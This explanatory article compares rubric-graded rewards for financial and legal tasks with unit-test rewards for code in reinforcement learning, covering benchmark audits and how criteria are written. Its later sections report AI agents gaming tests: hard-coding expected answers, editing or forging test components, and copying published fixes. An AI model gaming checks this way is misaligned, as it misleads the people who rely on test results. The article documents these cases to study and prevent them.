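# Rubric-based rewards in finance and law, compared with unit-test rewards in code

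## Why finance and law need a different reward from code

Rubric-based reward is a way to train large language models on work that no computer program can mark as simply right or wrong. Someone writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the task. A second language model judges which criteria each answer meets, and the training algorithm uses the combined score to steer the first model towards higher-scoring answers. Developers took up the method because reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and adjusts to the scores they earn, had worked best in mathematics and programming, where software can do the marking. Wolfe observes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that progress elsewhere has been less uniform. A credit memo or a legal opinion has no answer key, or has one for only part of its content.

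### How a model learns from a reward

The model being trained is called the policy. In each round, it receives a prompt, such as a programming problem, and writes several answers. Each answer is called a rollout. If the task takes many steps, such as searching a folder of contracts, the whole sequence of actions is one rollout. A verifier, which is any procedure that evaluates an answer, then supplies a reward. In the simple version that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The training algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.

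Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm in this field, compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt, using the average and spread of the group's rewards (*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Suppose the policy writes four programs and one of them works. The average reward is 0.25. The working program's reward is 0.75 above the average, so that program becomes more likely. The three failures are 0.25 below the average and become less likely. An answer's distance from the average is called its advantage.

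The absolute size of a reward therefore hardly matters. The policy learns as little from four answers that all score 0.9 as from four that all score 0, because none scores higher than the others. Brendan Foody is chief executive of Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write and grade training tasks. In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he says that, as a rule of thumb, the ideal task is one the policy fails on a single try but gets right once or twice in sixteen. He calls the prospect of learning "sort of hopeless" if all sixteen attempts are totally wrong.

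### Where the reward comes from

For code, a program computes the reward by running the policy's answer against a suite of unit tests, small programs that each feed the code an input and check the result. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced RLVR as a simplification of an older method. RLVR keeps that method's training objective but replaces the learned model that produced the score with a verification function. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other fields where this works, including symbolic algebra, formal proofs, games with a winner, and factual questions that a database lookup can settle. According to the guide, RLVR removes the errors of a learned reward, but a policy can still find code that passes weak tests without being correct.

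The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and use its output as the reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls that early on, only humans could supply reliable feedback for training reward models. The method suits any subject in which people have preferences, including finance and law. But it needs many comparisons, and Wolfe also points to a loss of control, because preferences arrive in bulk without stated reasons. A bank that cares far more about a wrong interest rate than about a clumsy sentence cannot state that priority directly. The reward model may also base its scores on length or formatting, which happen to correlate with the answers people chose.

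Developers can skip the preference data and have an existing language model, called the judge, grade the answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline in which the judge saw the prompt and the answer and gave a mark from 1 to 10, which was rescaled to between 0 and 1 and used as the reward. This method costs little and needs almost no preparation, but the judge has to work out what a good answer would contain, and the mark doesn't show why it was given. Wolfe lists known biases of such judges: they tend to favour longer answers and answers they wrote themselves, and they do badly on problems they could not solve.

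With a rubric, a judge still grades each memo, but it answers several narrow questions instead of "how good is this memo?" For example, does the memo state the leverage ratio correctly, does it mention the breach, and does it avoid recommending something the contract forbids? Each question is a criterion that an answer either satisfies or does not, and each criterion has a weight. Gunjal and colleagues used between 7 and 20 criteria per prompt, labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. Because the criteria are scored separately, an answer can earn partial credit. This matters in GRPO, since four imperfect memos will usually get different scores, and the group will still have a best and a worst.

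The word "rubric" has a broader meaning in some software. In Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, the documentation for a training toolkit, the term covers any reusable piece of a reward calculation, including a check that code compiles.

### What a program can check in a financial or legal answer

Suppose a manufacturer owes $48 million and earned $12 million last year before interest, tax and depreciation. Its loan agreement caps debt at 3.5 times those earnings, and its bank asks a model whether to waive the breach. A program can confirm that the ratio is 4.0, which is over the cap, and compare the reporting date in the memo with the one in the agreement. But whether the bank should grant the waiver depends on whether the fall in earnings is temporary and what the collateral would fetch in a forced sale, and two experienced credit officers could disagree about it without either having made a mistake.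 *Welcome to The Era of Evals* (Foody, 2025) puts investment memos and legal briefs among the "subjective domains" partly because experts often hold several valid opinions about the same piece of work.

Scale AI, a company that sells training data and services, illustrates its rubrics for law with a real tax dispute. RGIS Inventory Specialists uses its own equipment and software to count stock for shops. It argued that West Virginia should exempt this service from sales tax as electronic data processing, and it lost. Scale's rubric includes criteria such as whether the answer identifies the outcome, applies the right section of the state code, and explains that the court took the "true object" of the service to be counting. A lookup could check the outcome and section number, but a reader has to judge the explanation, though the reader can compare it with the published ruling.

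The company in the same dispute could instead have asked, on the day the tax bill arrived, whether to contest it. The filing deadline follows from the statute and the date on the notice. A database can show whether every case cited in the advice exists, though a real case may still not support the point it is cited for. No database records whether contesting the assessment is sound advice. Even the eventual judgment would not fully settle that, because the outcome depends on the facts as well as on how well the challenge was prepared.

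A task is verifiable when a program can determine whether the answer is right. It is non-verifiable when "no such automatic oracle exists", as *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) puts it. The loan memo and the tax advice are semi-verifiable because calculation or lookup can check some parts of a good answer, while others need judgement. Authors use these labels inconsistently. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) calls rubric-graded tasks in medicine, law and finance semi-verifiable, while *Autorubric* (2026) classifies rubric-graded tasks as non-verifiable.

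Professional tasks also differ in how much of the work can be checked. The sample legal task in Foody's talk provides a folder of messages and files and asks for an oil tanker company's maximum total liability under a statute, a question that comes close to having a single right answer. Other tasks are only partly checkable. If a developer rewarded only the checkable part of the lending case, the policy would learn to compute 4.0 reliably, but its reward would not distinguish a careful recommendation from a reckless one.

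### From fixed principles to a rubric for each prompt

Training against written standards began with safety. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, gave a language model a fixed set of principles in plain English and used that model's feedback in place of some human feedback. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) trace this approach to Constitutional AI, followed by Rule Based Rewards (2024), which turned written rules directly into rewards for safe behaviour. According to Wolfe, safety was a natural place to begin because safety policies change often. Under RLHF, every change meant adjusting the preference data or collecting it again, whereas a list of written rules is easy to edit.

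Principles of this kind apply to every prompt. Shan and Shao use probability notation to show how rubrics differ. A constitution is a distribution over possible criteria, P(R), fixed before anyone has seen the prompt. A rubric for a particular prompt x comes from the conditional distribution P(R | x), which reflects the criteria that matter for that prompt. For example, "be accurate" applies to every loan memo, while a rubric for one particular memo might check that it "states that the ratio exceeds 3.5". They add that the notation does not imply that every method performs exact Bayesian inference, so it is more a way of sorting methods than an explanation of why any of them works.

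Researchers used prompt-specific criteria to evaluate models before using them in training. *LMUnit* (2024) proposed "natural language unit tests", which are explicit statements that a scoring model uses to grade an answer. It found that expert raters agreed with one another more when they used such tests than when they stated a plain preference. In 2025, physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation in the medical benchmark HealthBench. *PRBench* (2025) took a similar approach to finance and law, on the grounds that tests of mathematics and science reveal little about professional work.

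Two papers from July 2025 applied the idea to training. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) generated checklists for 130,000 instructions from real chats. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every item, and a small program also checked items that were exact enough, such as "does the response contain the letter R at least three times?" The scores were used to choose the better of two answers, and the model then trained on those pairs. This is a form of preference training, related to the loop described above but not the same.

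In a paper presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used the rubric score directly as the reward in GRPO, with sixteen answers per prompt. Rubrics written for each prompt worked better than one generic list of criteria for all prompts. They attributed this to requirements and common errors that the generic list missed. Their prompts came from medicine and science, about 20,000 of each, so the result applies to finance and law only by analogy.

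By then the method had spread widely enough to need surveys. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) describe its history as a reaction to RLVR, whose success in mathematics and code exposed a gap in open-ended tasks. In their account, researchers then began to train models with rubrics, which had been used to measure them. They put rubrics that draw on professional standards, such as statutes and financial guidelines, in a separate category. Shan and Shao tabulate nineteen methods for text, software agents, images and audio, none of which has finance or law as its listed domain.

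The experiments that cover finance and law are small. Plesner and colleagues had 3,600 training tasks in medicine, but only 269 in finance and 225 in law.

### The analogy with unit tests, and who makes it

All this work comes with a strong claim that a rubric does for professional work what a test suite does for code. The argument is that once an expert's standard is written down, a machine can apply it to thousands of attempts, and reinforcement learning can proceed as it did in programming. Foody says in the Sequoia Capital talk that "Verifiers could be rubrics or unit tests", and Scale AI describes a rubric as a checklist of "smaller, verifiable sub-questions". Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, a venture investor's overview, goes too far when it describes each item as concrete enough for a program to check. In the training work described so far, a language model judges most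 criteria, and it can be wrong about them.

Gunjal and colleagues show mathematically that RLVR is a special case of rubric reward, in which the rubric has a single criterion with a weight of 1 and a program decides whether it is met. This shows that both kinds of verdict fit into the same formula, but not that a judge's reading of a legal argument deserves the trust that developers place in a test run. A footnote in *Autorubric* describes rubric rewards as "interpretable but not deterministically verifiable", and Plesner and colleagues write that rubrics extend beyond verifiable domains but depend strongly on the quality of the verifier.

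Many of the people who say finance and law need a different reward from code sell rubrics or the labour that goes into them. Mercor charges by the task, and Foody mentions a price of $2,000 for a legal task and a range of $50 to $10,000 across tasks. Scale AI employed the researchers behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, and its *Expert AI Training Data* advertises specialists in finance and law. Labelbox's *Knowledge work rubrics for frontier RL* is a sales page aimed at the same two fields. All four researchers behind *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* list Handshake AI as an affiliation, and Buteau names the company as a supplier of expert data in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*.

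Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, reported for CNN an estimate of at least $17 billion for the business of having experts grade and teach models. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were advertising that rate for attorneys in October 2026. The claim may still be true, and these companies have probably seen more rubrics fail than anyone else has. But this much money is a reason to look for evidence that they did not produce, or that goes against their interest.

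JudgmentBench, published by Snorkel AI, which also sells training data, had more than 50 practising attorneys assess answers to 30 legal tasks, both by rubric and by comparing answers in pairs. The pairwise comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order of quality, while the rubric scores had a correlation of 0.150, barely better than chance. The weak rubric result matters for training because GRPO learns only from the differences in score between answers in a group.

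## How unit tests become a reward, and where they err

People who say rubrics can do for finance and law what tests did for code assume that tests grade code reliably. Several audits published in 2026 found higher error rates than most people would expect from a reward called "verifiable".

### From code to a number

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a teaching version of the basic procedure in a few lines of Python. The program creates a temporary folder, saves the policy's code in one file and the tests in another, and runs the tests with a standard test runner. The reward is 1 if every test passes within three seconds and 0 otherwise. According to a comment in the program, real training needs a hardened sandbox, an isolated environment where code can run without touching anything outside. The precaution makes sense because the policy's code comes from a half-trained model and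 nobody has read it.

Longer tasks work similarly, but the policy acts as an agent, issuing commands, reading the output and editing files over many steps before it submits its work. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a set-up for repairing bugs in real software projects. Each task runs in its own container, a sealed package of files and programs, with no internet connection. The set-up also needs a command filter, because an agent that can run any command will try dangerous ones, including some that would sabotage the tests. In the container-based runs that *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) timed, computing the test reward took about 15 seconds, compared with more than four minutes for the agent's work.

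Repair tasks need two groups of tests. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes resolved problems from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the developers' fixes and tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, and are used to catch repairs that break something else. The model sees neither group and has to work from the problem description and the old code. *SWE-World* (2026) uses the usual rule, a reward of 1 if every test in both groups passes and 0 otherwise.

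### A function with three tests

A lender that charges interest by the day needs to know whether a year has 366 days. Suppose the policy must write a function that returns true for leap years and false for other years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must also be divisible by 400. The suite's three tests check that the function returns true for 2024 and false for 2023 and 1900. Here are four possible rollouts.

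| What the program returns | 2024 | 2023 | 1900 | All-pass reward | Pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True if the year divides by 4 | pass | pass | fail | 0 | 2/3 |
| Always false | fail | pass | pass | 0 | 2/3 |
| True if it divides by 4 but not by 100 | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 1 |
| The full rule | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 1 |

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the pass-rate and all-pass rewards. For a program run on K tests, let sᵢ be 1 if the program passes test i and 0 if it fails. The pass rate is r = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K. The pass-rate reward is r, and the all-pass reward is 1 if r = 1 and 0 otherwise.

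In this example, partial credit gives the same score of 2/3 to a program that lacks one exception and to one that ignores its input. Li and colleagues observed the same weakness in real training. The fraction of tests passed was a poor guide to how close a program was to being right, and pass-rate rewards did not reliably improve final performance.

Another formula, compared in *RefineRL* (2026), counts only the tests passed before the first failure. With the tests in the order shown, the divide-by-4 program still scores 2/3 and the always-false program drops to 0. But if 2024 comes last, the always-false program scores 2/3 and the better divide-by-4 program only 1/3, so the scores depend on the order in which the tests happen to be listed. *RefineRL* proposes squaring this fraction, which reduces the credit for passing a few early tests.

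The program in the third row wrongly classifies 2000 as a non-leap year. Both rules still give it full marks because no test in the suite uses a year divisible by 400, and no formula for combining the verdicts can correct for the missing test.

The same function can illustrate a repair task. Suppose the project already contains the divide-by-4 version and a user reports that it gets 1900 wrong. The 1900 test is now fail-to-pass, and the other two are pass-to-pass. A policy that replaced the function with "always false" would pass the 1900 test but fail the 2024 test.

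### Repeatability, execution and correctness

People often call unit tests objective, but the word combines three separate properties. A check is repeatable if the same code gets the same verdict every time, execution-based if the verdict comes from running the code instead of reading it, and correct if the verdict is right.

Ordinary tests run the code, but a reward that looks like a test result can be produced without running it. *SWE-World* replaces containers with a language model that receives the agent's changes, the reference fix and the tests, and simulates the test run. The model returns a test report and, following the standard rule, a reward of 1 or 0, but both are based on its prediction of what the code would do.

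Unit tests usually give the same result each time they run on the same code, but there are exceptions. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on identical code, for instance because it depends on timing. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe how they overhauled SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. They found that in 16 tasks the list of required tests named an entire file, so any flaky or unrelated failure in that file would cause a correct answer to fail. The grading software also caused failures. One test runner started up to 128 parallel processes on small files and crashed with the message "no tests ran". For projects written in Go, the grader ran the whole project's tests, and some runs ran out of memory or time. OpenAI adds that some of the original SWE-bench tests could fail because of the operating system or the Python version.

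Correctness is a much harder standard. Dan and colleagues call a task valid only if its tests accept every solution that satisfies the instruction and reject all others. The leap-year suite fails the second condition because it approves the wrong program every time. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) similarly requires test suites to accept the reference solution and expose plausible but wrong programs.

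Under this definition, correctness depends on the instruction. A test suite that works well for a software project can therefore be wrong as a reward if the instruction given to the policy omits something the tests require.

### Correct code that fails

In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that engineers had screened for unfair tests in 2024, with three experts on each problem. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each. At least 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails before any test checks its behavior. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered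 functionality that was not in the problem description. One such task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI examined problems that a model kept failing, where unfair tests are likely to be concentrated. But the 82 problems found to be flawed make up about 16% of the 500, so the rate for the whole benchmark is at least that high even if the other 362 are all sound.

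OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew the advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. After a closer review by software agents, a researcher made the final call and judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%). In a separate review, with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

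OpenAI has an interest in this result, because it can attribute its models' failures on broken tests to the benchmark. But Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, also reported extensive defects. They repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). For nearly half of the 480, the repair concerned only the grading files or facts about the environment, so 66% is not the rate of wrong verdicts. OpenAI's complaint most closely matches 156 tasks, 21% of the total, in which the tests required something that the instruction omitted or contradicted. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

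A small change to the instruction was enough to repair one task, which asked for a scan of the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the program was to use the name of its folder instead. Two agents followed this rule and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No earlier configuration had solved the task, but all five systems in the comparison did once the instruction said to remove the suffix.

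These faults come from how people collect the tasks. Developers wrote the tests to confirm one change, often after a long discussion that the policy never sees. OpenAI notes that the developers were not trying to write tests that any valid solution could pass.

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found far fewer wrongful rejections. In its paper *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed 31 patches, or sets of code changes, that the tests had rejected, covering 27 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The tests had rejected valid work in only one of the 27 problems. The sample was small and not designed to be random. The two findings also conflict less than they appear to, because a patch can be wrong even when the problem has an unfair test. Unfair tests do the most harm when the policy can write correct code, which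 may be why so many of these faults were found only in 2026.

Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, estimated both kinds of error on SWE-Bench Pro using 30 tasks, with ten model configurations and three attempts each. ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026) reports that the tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected right ones 24% of the time. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the tests were wrong in roughly a third of trials, which matches these figures if both percentages are shares of all trials. A language model decided which patches were right, so the estimates depend on the same kind of judge that rubric rewards use.

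All these numbers describe benchmarks, which get more scrutiny than most training data. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) studies 51,000 tasks drawn from training environments. Scale AI's contracted engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flagged problems in 731 tasks. At that rate, reviewing 51,000 tasks would take about 28,000 hours. The tests in such collections are probably no cleaner than those in the benchmarks.

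### Wrong or unwanted code that passes

Incorrect programs that pass the tests are harder to find than correct ones that fail, because they look like successes and leave no failure to investigate. OpenAI's February audit started from failures, so it was unlikely to find many incorrect programs that had passed.

Audits that look directly for weak tests find a moderate number. Engineers in OpenAI's July review named low coverage as the most common fault in 9.4% of all SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks for insufficient tests. In one, the policy had to add a cache, a store of recent results, but the tests covered only error handling, so a cache that saved nothing would have passed. For SWE-bench Verified, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that 5.2% of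 tasks have insufficient tests. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* summarises two studies with much larger figures. Success rates in those studies fell by more than half after filtering, but the filter also removed tasks that gave away the solution.

The share of weak test suites probably grows with program size. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see a suite that tested each feature separately, but not a second suite that tested the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping one at a time, while a hidden test would use both in a single query. Frontier agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage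 points lower. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. That seems too broad, because an agent that builds two features separately and fails to make them work together may simply have written bad software. But if the visible test suite supplied the reward, training would reinforce the broken database as strongly as a working one, whatever the cause of the failure.

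Maintainers may also reject code that works. METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would any contribution, without telling them which patches came from a model. They would not have merged about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. Maintainers' reviews are not perfectly consistent, and these maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches that the projects had accepted years before. After METR scaled its results to that baseline, the maintainers' approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate.

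Some of the rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which SWE-bench's tests don't measure. METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, as a human contributor could. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better. Even so, the result weakens the idea that code is a fully verifiable domain. Part of what maintainers want from a patch is a matter of judgement, and an all-pass reward does not train the policy to provide it.

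### Gaming the tests

One *SpecBench* agent, asked to write a compiler, produced 2,900 lines that mostly stored the expected answers to the visible tests. This is gaming, because the program passes the tests without working as a compiler.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat on unit tests. It alters the tests to contradict the written specification and tells the models to follow the specification. A solution that follows the specification must then fail, so every pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered tasks from real software projects, but only 2.9% of a matching set of short programming problems. The models could read and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions, which made cheating easier than in ordinary SWE-bench. On another set of short problems, stricter wording in the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate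 from 92% to 1%.

Newer measurements vary just as widely. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) re-examined passes on the original version of SWE-Bench Pro and classed 36 of 49 by Claude Fable 5 and 71 of 104 by GPT-5.6 Sol as violations. The counts for their successors were 4 of 36 for Fable 5.1 and 0 of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. But Fable 5 had only 1 violation in 67 passes on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, so a high rate may reflect how easy a benchmark makes cheating as much as the model's tendency to cheat. On SWE-Bench Pro, violations often involved internet access. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied published fixes word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With the code-hosting site GitHub blocked, only 237 of those solutions held up.

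*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) offers some evidence that training with such rewards may make models cheat more. It tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with shortcuts they could exploit, and the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning was associated with substantially higher rates, though the models also differed in other ways. Sonnet's 0% rate suggests that developers can train models not to cheat, at least on tasks of this difficulty. Simple changes to the environment removed 87.7% of the exploits without lowering success on the tasks.

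Testers can make cheating harder in several ways. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research institute Epoch AI describes blocking network access and deleting the part of a project's history that contains the fix. Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, which nearly eliminated successful cheating but also lowered honest performance. Dan and colleagues copy the agent's patch into a fresh container and run the tests there, so changes outside the patch don't count. In several runs, this exposed agents that had forged a missing software component outside the patch. Because a forgery inside the patch would be copied too, they also inspect the patches for signs of forgery.

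## Writing criteria for a financial or legal task

Software developers write tests for their own use, and people training a model can reuse them, but banks and law firms keep little that can be reused this way. To write a rubric for a credit memo, someone who knows lending has to decide what a good memo contains and turn that into statements that someone else could mark true or false.

*PRBench*, which Scale AI released in November 2025, is by its makers' count the largest public collection of such statements for finance and law. Scale recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 600 finance tasks, 500 legal tasks and 19,356 criteria. The legal contributors all had law degrees. The finance contributors needed a master's degree, a Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years of experience. Scale asked for questions that the contributors or their clients would really ask, and discouraged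 exam-style questions. It also encouraged contributors to hint at the jurisdiction, partly because a question tied to one place leaves less room for opinion in the rubric.

Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, each with a whole-number weight from −10 to +10, excluding 0. The expert first assigned each criterion to one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then chose a weight from that level's range. Scale says this order makes the weights more consistent. A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and software checked whether the criteria followed Scale's design rules.

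### A rubric for a loan covenant

Suppose a company's loan agreement contains a covenant, a condition the borrower must meet. The covenant caps net debt (borrowings less cash) at 3.5 times EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). Net debt is $420 million and EBITDA is $115 million. The company has just bought a competitor and expects $10 million a year in synergies, the gains from combining the two businesses. Its finance director asks a model whether the company complies with the covenant and what to do next.

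Leverage is 420 / 115 = 3.65, so the company is in breach. If the expected synergies counted as earnings, the ratio would be 420 / 125 = 3.36 and the company would not be in breach. Some loan agreements allow this adjustment, but this one forbids it. A lending specialist might write the following rubric, shown with PRBench's levels. The cure period in C3 is the time a borrower has to fix a breach.

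| Criterion | The memo... | Weight | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | states that leverage is 3.65 times EBITDA | +10 | Critically important |
| C2 | concludes that the company has breached the cap | +8 | Critically important |
| C3 | states the agreement's cure period | +5 | Important |
| C4 | advises the company to seek a waiver from its lenders | +3 | Slightly important |
| C5 | treats the $10 million of synergies as allowed | −8 | Critically detrimental |

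C4 has a low weight because it is the most debatable criterion. If the agreement permits it, the owners could instead contribute $17.5 million of new equity, which would cut net debt to $402.5 million and the ratio to exactly 3.5. A specialist who preferred that solution would have written a different C4.

Scale's rules explain most of the wording. A criterion must be correct, because if a specialist mistyped 3.65 as 3.56, every accurate memo would lose ten points. It must be objective, so that most readers would agree on whether an answer satisfies it. It must also be self-contained, with all the information needed to mark an answer, because the judge may have no other source. C1 therefore gives the number instead of asking for "the correct leverage", and the full text of C3 would state the cure period in days. In *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives only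 the answer and one criterion, without the question.

Criteria must also be atomic, meaning that each tests one thing, and the list must cover every aspect of a perfect answer without repetition. Scale forbids repetition so that an answer does not lose points twice for one mistake. The loan rubric does not strictly follow this rule. A memo that counts the synergies will usually report a ratio of 3.36 and no breach, so it misses the 18 points for C1 and C2 and loses another 8 under C5. The specialist might argue that the second deduction is justified because wrongly telling lenders the company is compliant is far worse than a slip in division.

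PRBench's own sample rubrics don't strictly follow the rules either. The finance sample asks how a bank should keep its liquidity above the regulatory minimum under stress. One criterion gives 10 points to an answer that states all four listed steps, so an answer with three earns the same as an answer with none. Another requires at least five of seven assumptions.

In the legal sample, a man in New Hampshire filmed a police officer who searched his house without a warrant, and the state charged the man with wiretapping because the video has sound. Three of the criteria, worth 8 points each, concern whether the officer could expect his words to stay private. One covers public places, one covers the house, and one covers both the house and the driveway.

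Criteria can also be split too finely. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI, another company that supplies expert-written training data, argue that taking atomicity literally can reward confidently wrong answers. They recommend the "smallest meaningful unit" instead. In the loan example, an author could split C1 into four criteria: the memo gives net debt as 420, gives EBITDA as 115, divides debt by EBITDA, and reports 3.65. A memo that copied both inputs correctly but got the ratio wrong would earn at least half the credit, even though the finance director couldn't use the result.

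### Repairing a vague criterion

An expert might first have written C5 as "The memo deals properly with the synergies." This fails as a criterion because two readers could disagree about what "properly" means. It also omits the fact that the agreement forbids the adjustment, which a judge needs if it has not seen the agreement.

A hurried author might write the criterion as "The memo mentions a ratio of 3.36", scored at −8. Anyone can mark that, but it penalises a careful memo that gives the figure to explain why the company can't use it. A better criterion tests how the memo treats the synergies, such as "The memo counts the $10 million of expected synergies as EBITDA when testing the cap." A judge can mark this from the memo alone, and it doesn't penalise a memo that raises the adjustment only to reject it.

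Some criteria penalise an answer merely for mentioning something. The New Hampshire rubric marks an answer down if it mentions *State v. Gerring*, even if the answer explains why the case does not apply.

The sign of the weight must also match the wording. If C5 said "The memo does not count the synergies" and kept its weight of −8, a correct memo would lose eight points. Scale avoids this by wording each criterion to check for the presence of something, good or bad. Gunjal and colleagues used models to write their medical and science datasets, which are less consistent. In their two sample rubrics, both pitfall criteria have a weight of −1, but one describes a fault (the answer "does not mention" a risk) and the other good behaviour (the answer "must not" make a particular error). A program that simply added up the weights of the criteria an answer met would penalise it for avoiding the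 error.

Surge AI's procedure is meant to catch such problems before training starts. The person writing the criteria reads several model answers, restates what the user wants and why, and then bases the criteria on that. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. Criteria based on the literal request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary.

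The author then tests each criterion on the judge. They grade a reference answer by hand and check that the judge gives the same verdict. Then they edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. For C5, the author could take a memo saying that the agreement excludes the synergies, change "excludes" to "includes", and run the judge again. One criterion that required a poem to "avoid alliteration" failed this kind of check because the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration. Its author fixed it by defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonants at the start of words. A second expert reviews each rubric, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements.

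Most of the prompts that went through this process involve business writing, scheduling and similar office work, which is quite different from work on a credit agreement. But the steps would transfer easily to financial and legal tasks, since none of them depends on the subject.

### What the 93.9% figure covers

After collecting PRBench's rubrics, Scale had experts who had not written the task review each criterion. They marked "agree" or "disagree" on whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and gave a short reason. They agreed 93.9% of the time. Rubrics average nearly 18 criteria, so an outside expert would reject about one criterion per rubric on average.

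The figure does not show that the rubrics are complete, because the reviewers judged only the criteria they were given. If the lending specialist had never thought of C3 and C5, a reviewer could approve the three remaining criteria and the acceptance rate would be 100%, even though the rubric would omit the deadline for fixing the breach and the penalty for relying on the forbidden synergies. Scale instructs its experts to cover every aspect of a perfect answer, but that instruction is weaker evidence of completeness than a check would be.

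A more direct check would be to have a second expert write a list without seeing the first, then compare the two. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses part of this procedure for general tasks such as chat, coding and science. Two annotators write rubrics independently, and a senior reviewer merges them, keeping only the criteria on which the annotators agree and removing any that are subjective, ambiguous or inessential. This should make the criteria more reliable, but it can make the rubric narrower. If one lending specialist wanted a waiver and the other wanted new equity, the merged loan rubric would omit C4 and have no criterion for what the company should do.

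### How far experts agree

Lawyers can agree closely when they apply a shared rubric to a narrow task. In *LP-Eval* (2026), two legal experts graded statements of law that models had drawn from court cases, and their agreement was 0.94 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect. AC1 can be much higher than the more common Cohen's kappa when most items receive the same grade, so this score should not be compared with kappa values such as the 0.589 for two experts marking PRBench answers. The tasks also differ, because lawyers have much less room to disagree about a statement of what a case decided than about advice on how to defend a client.

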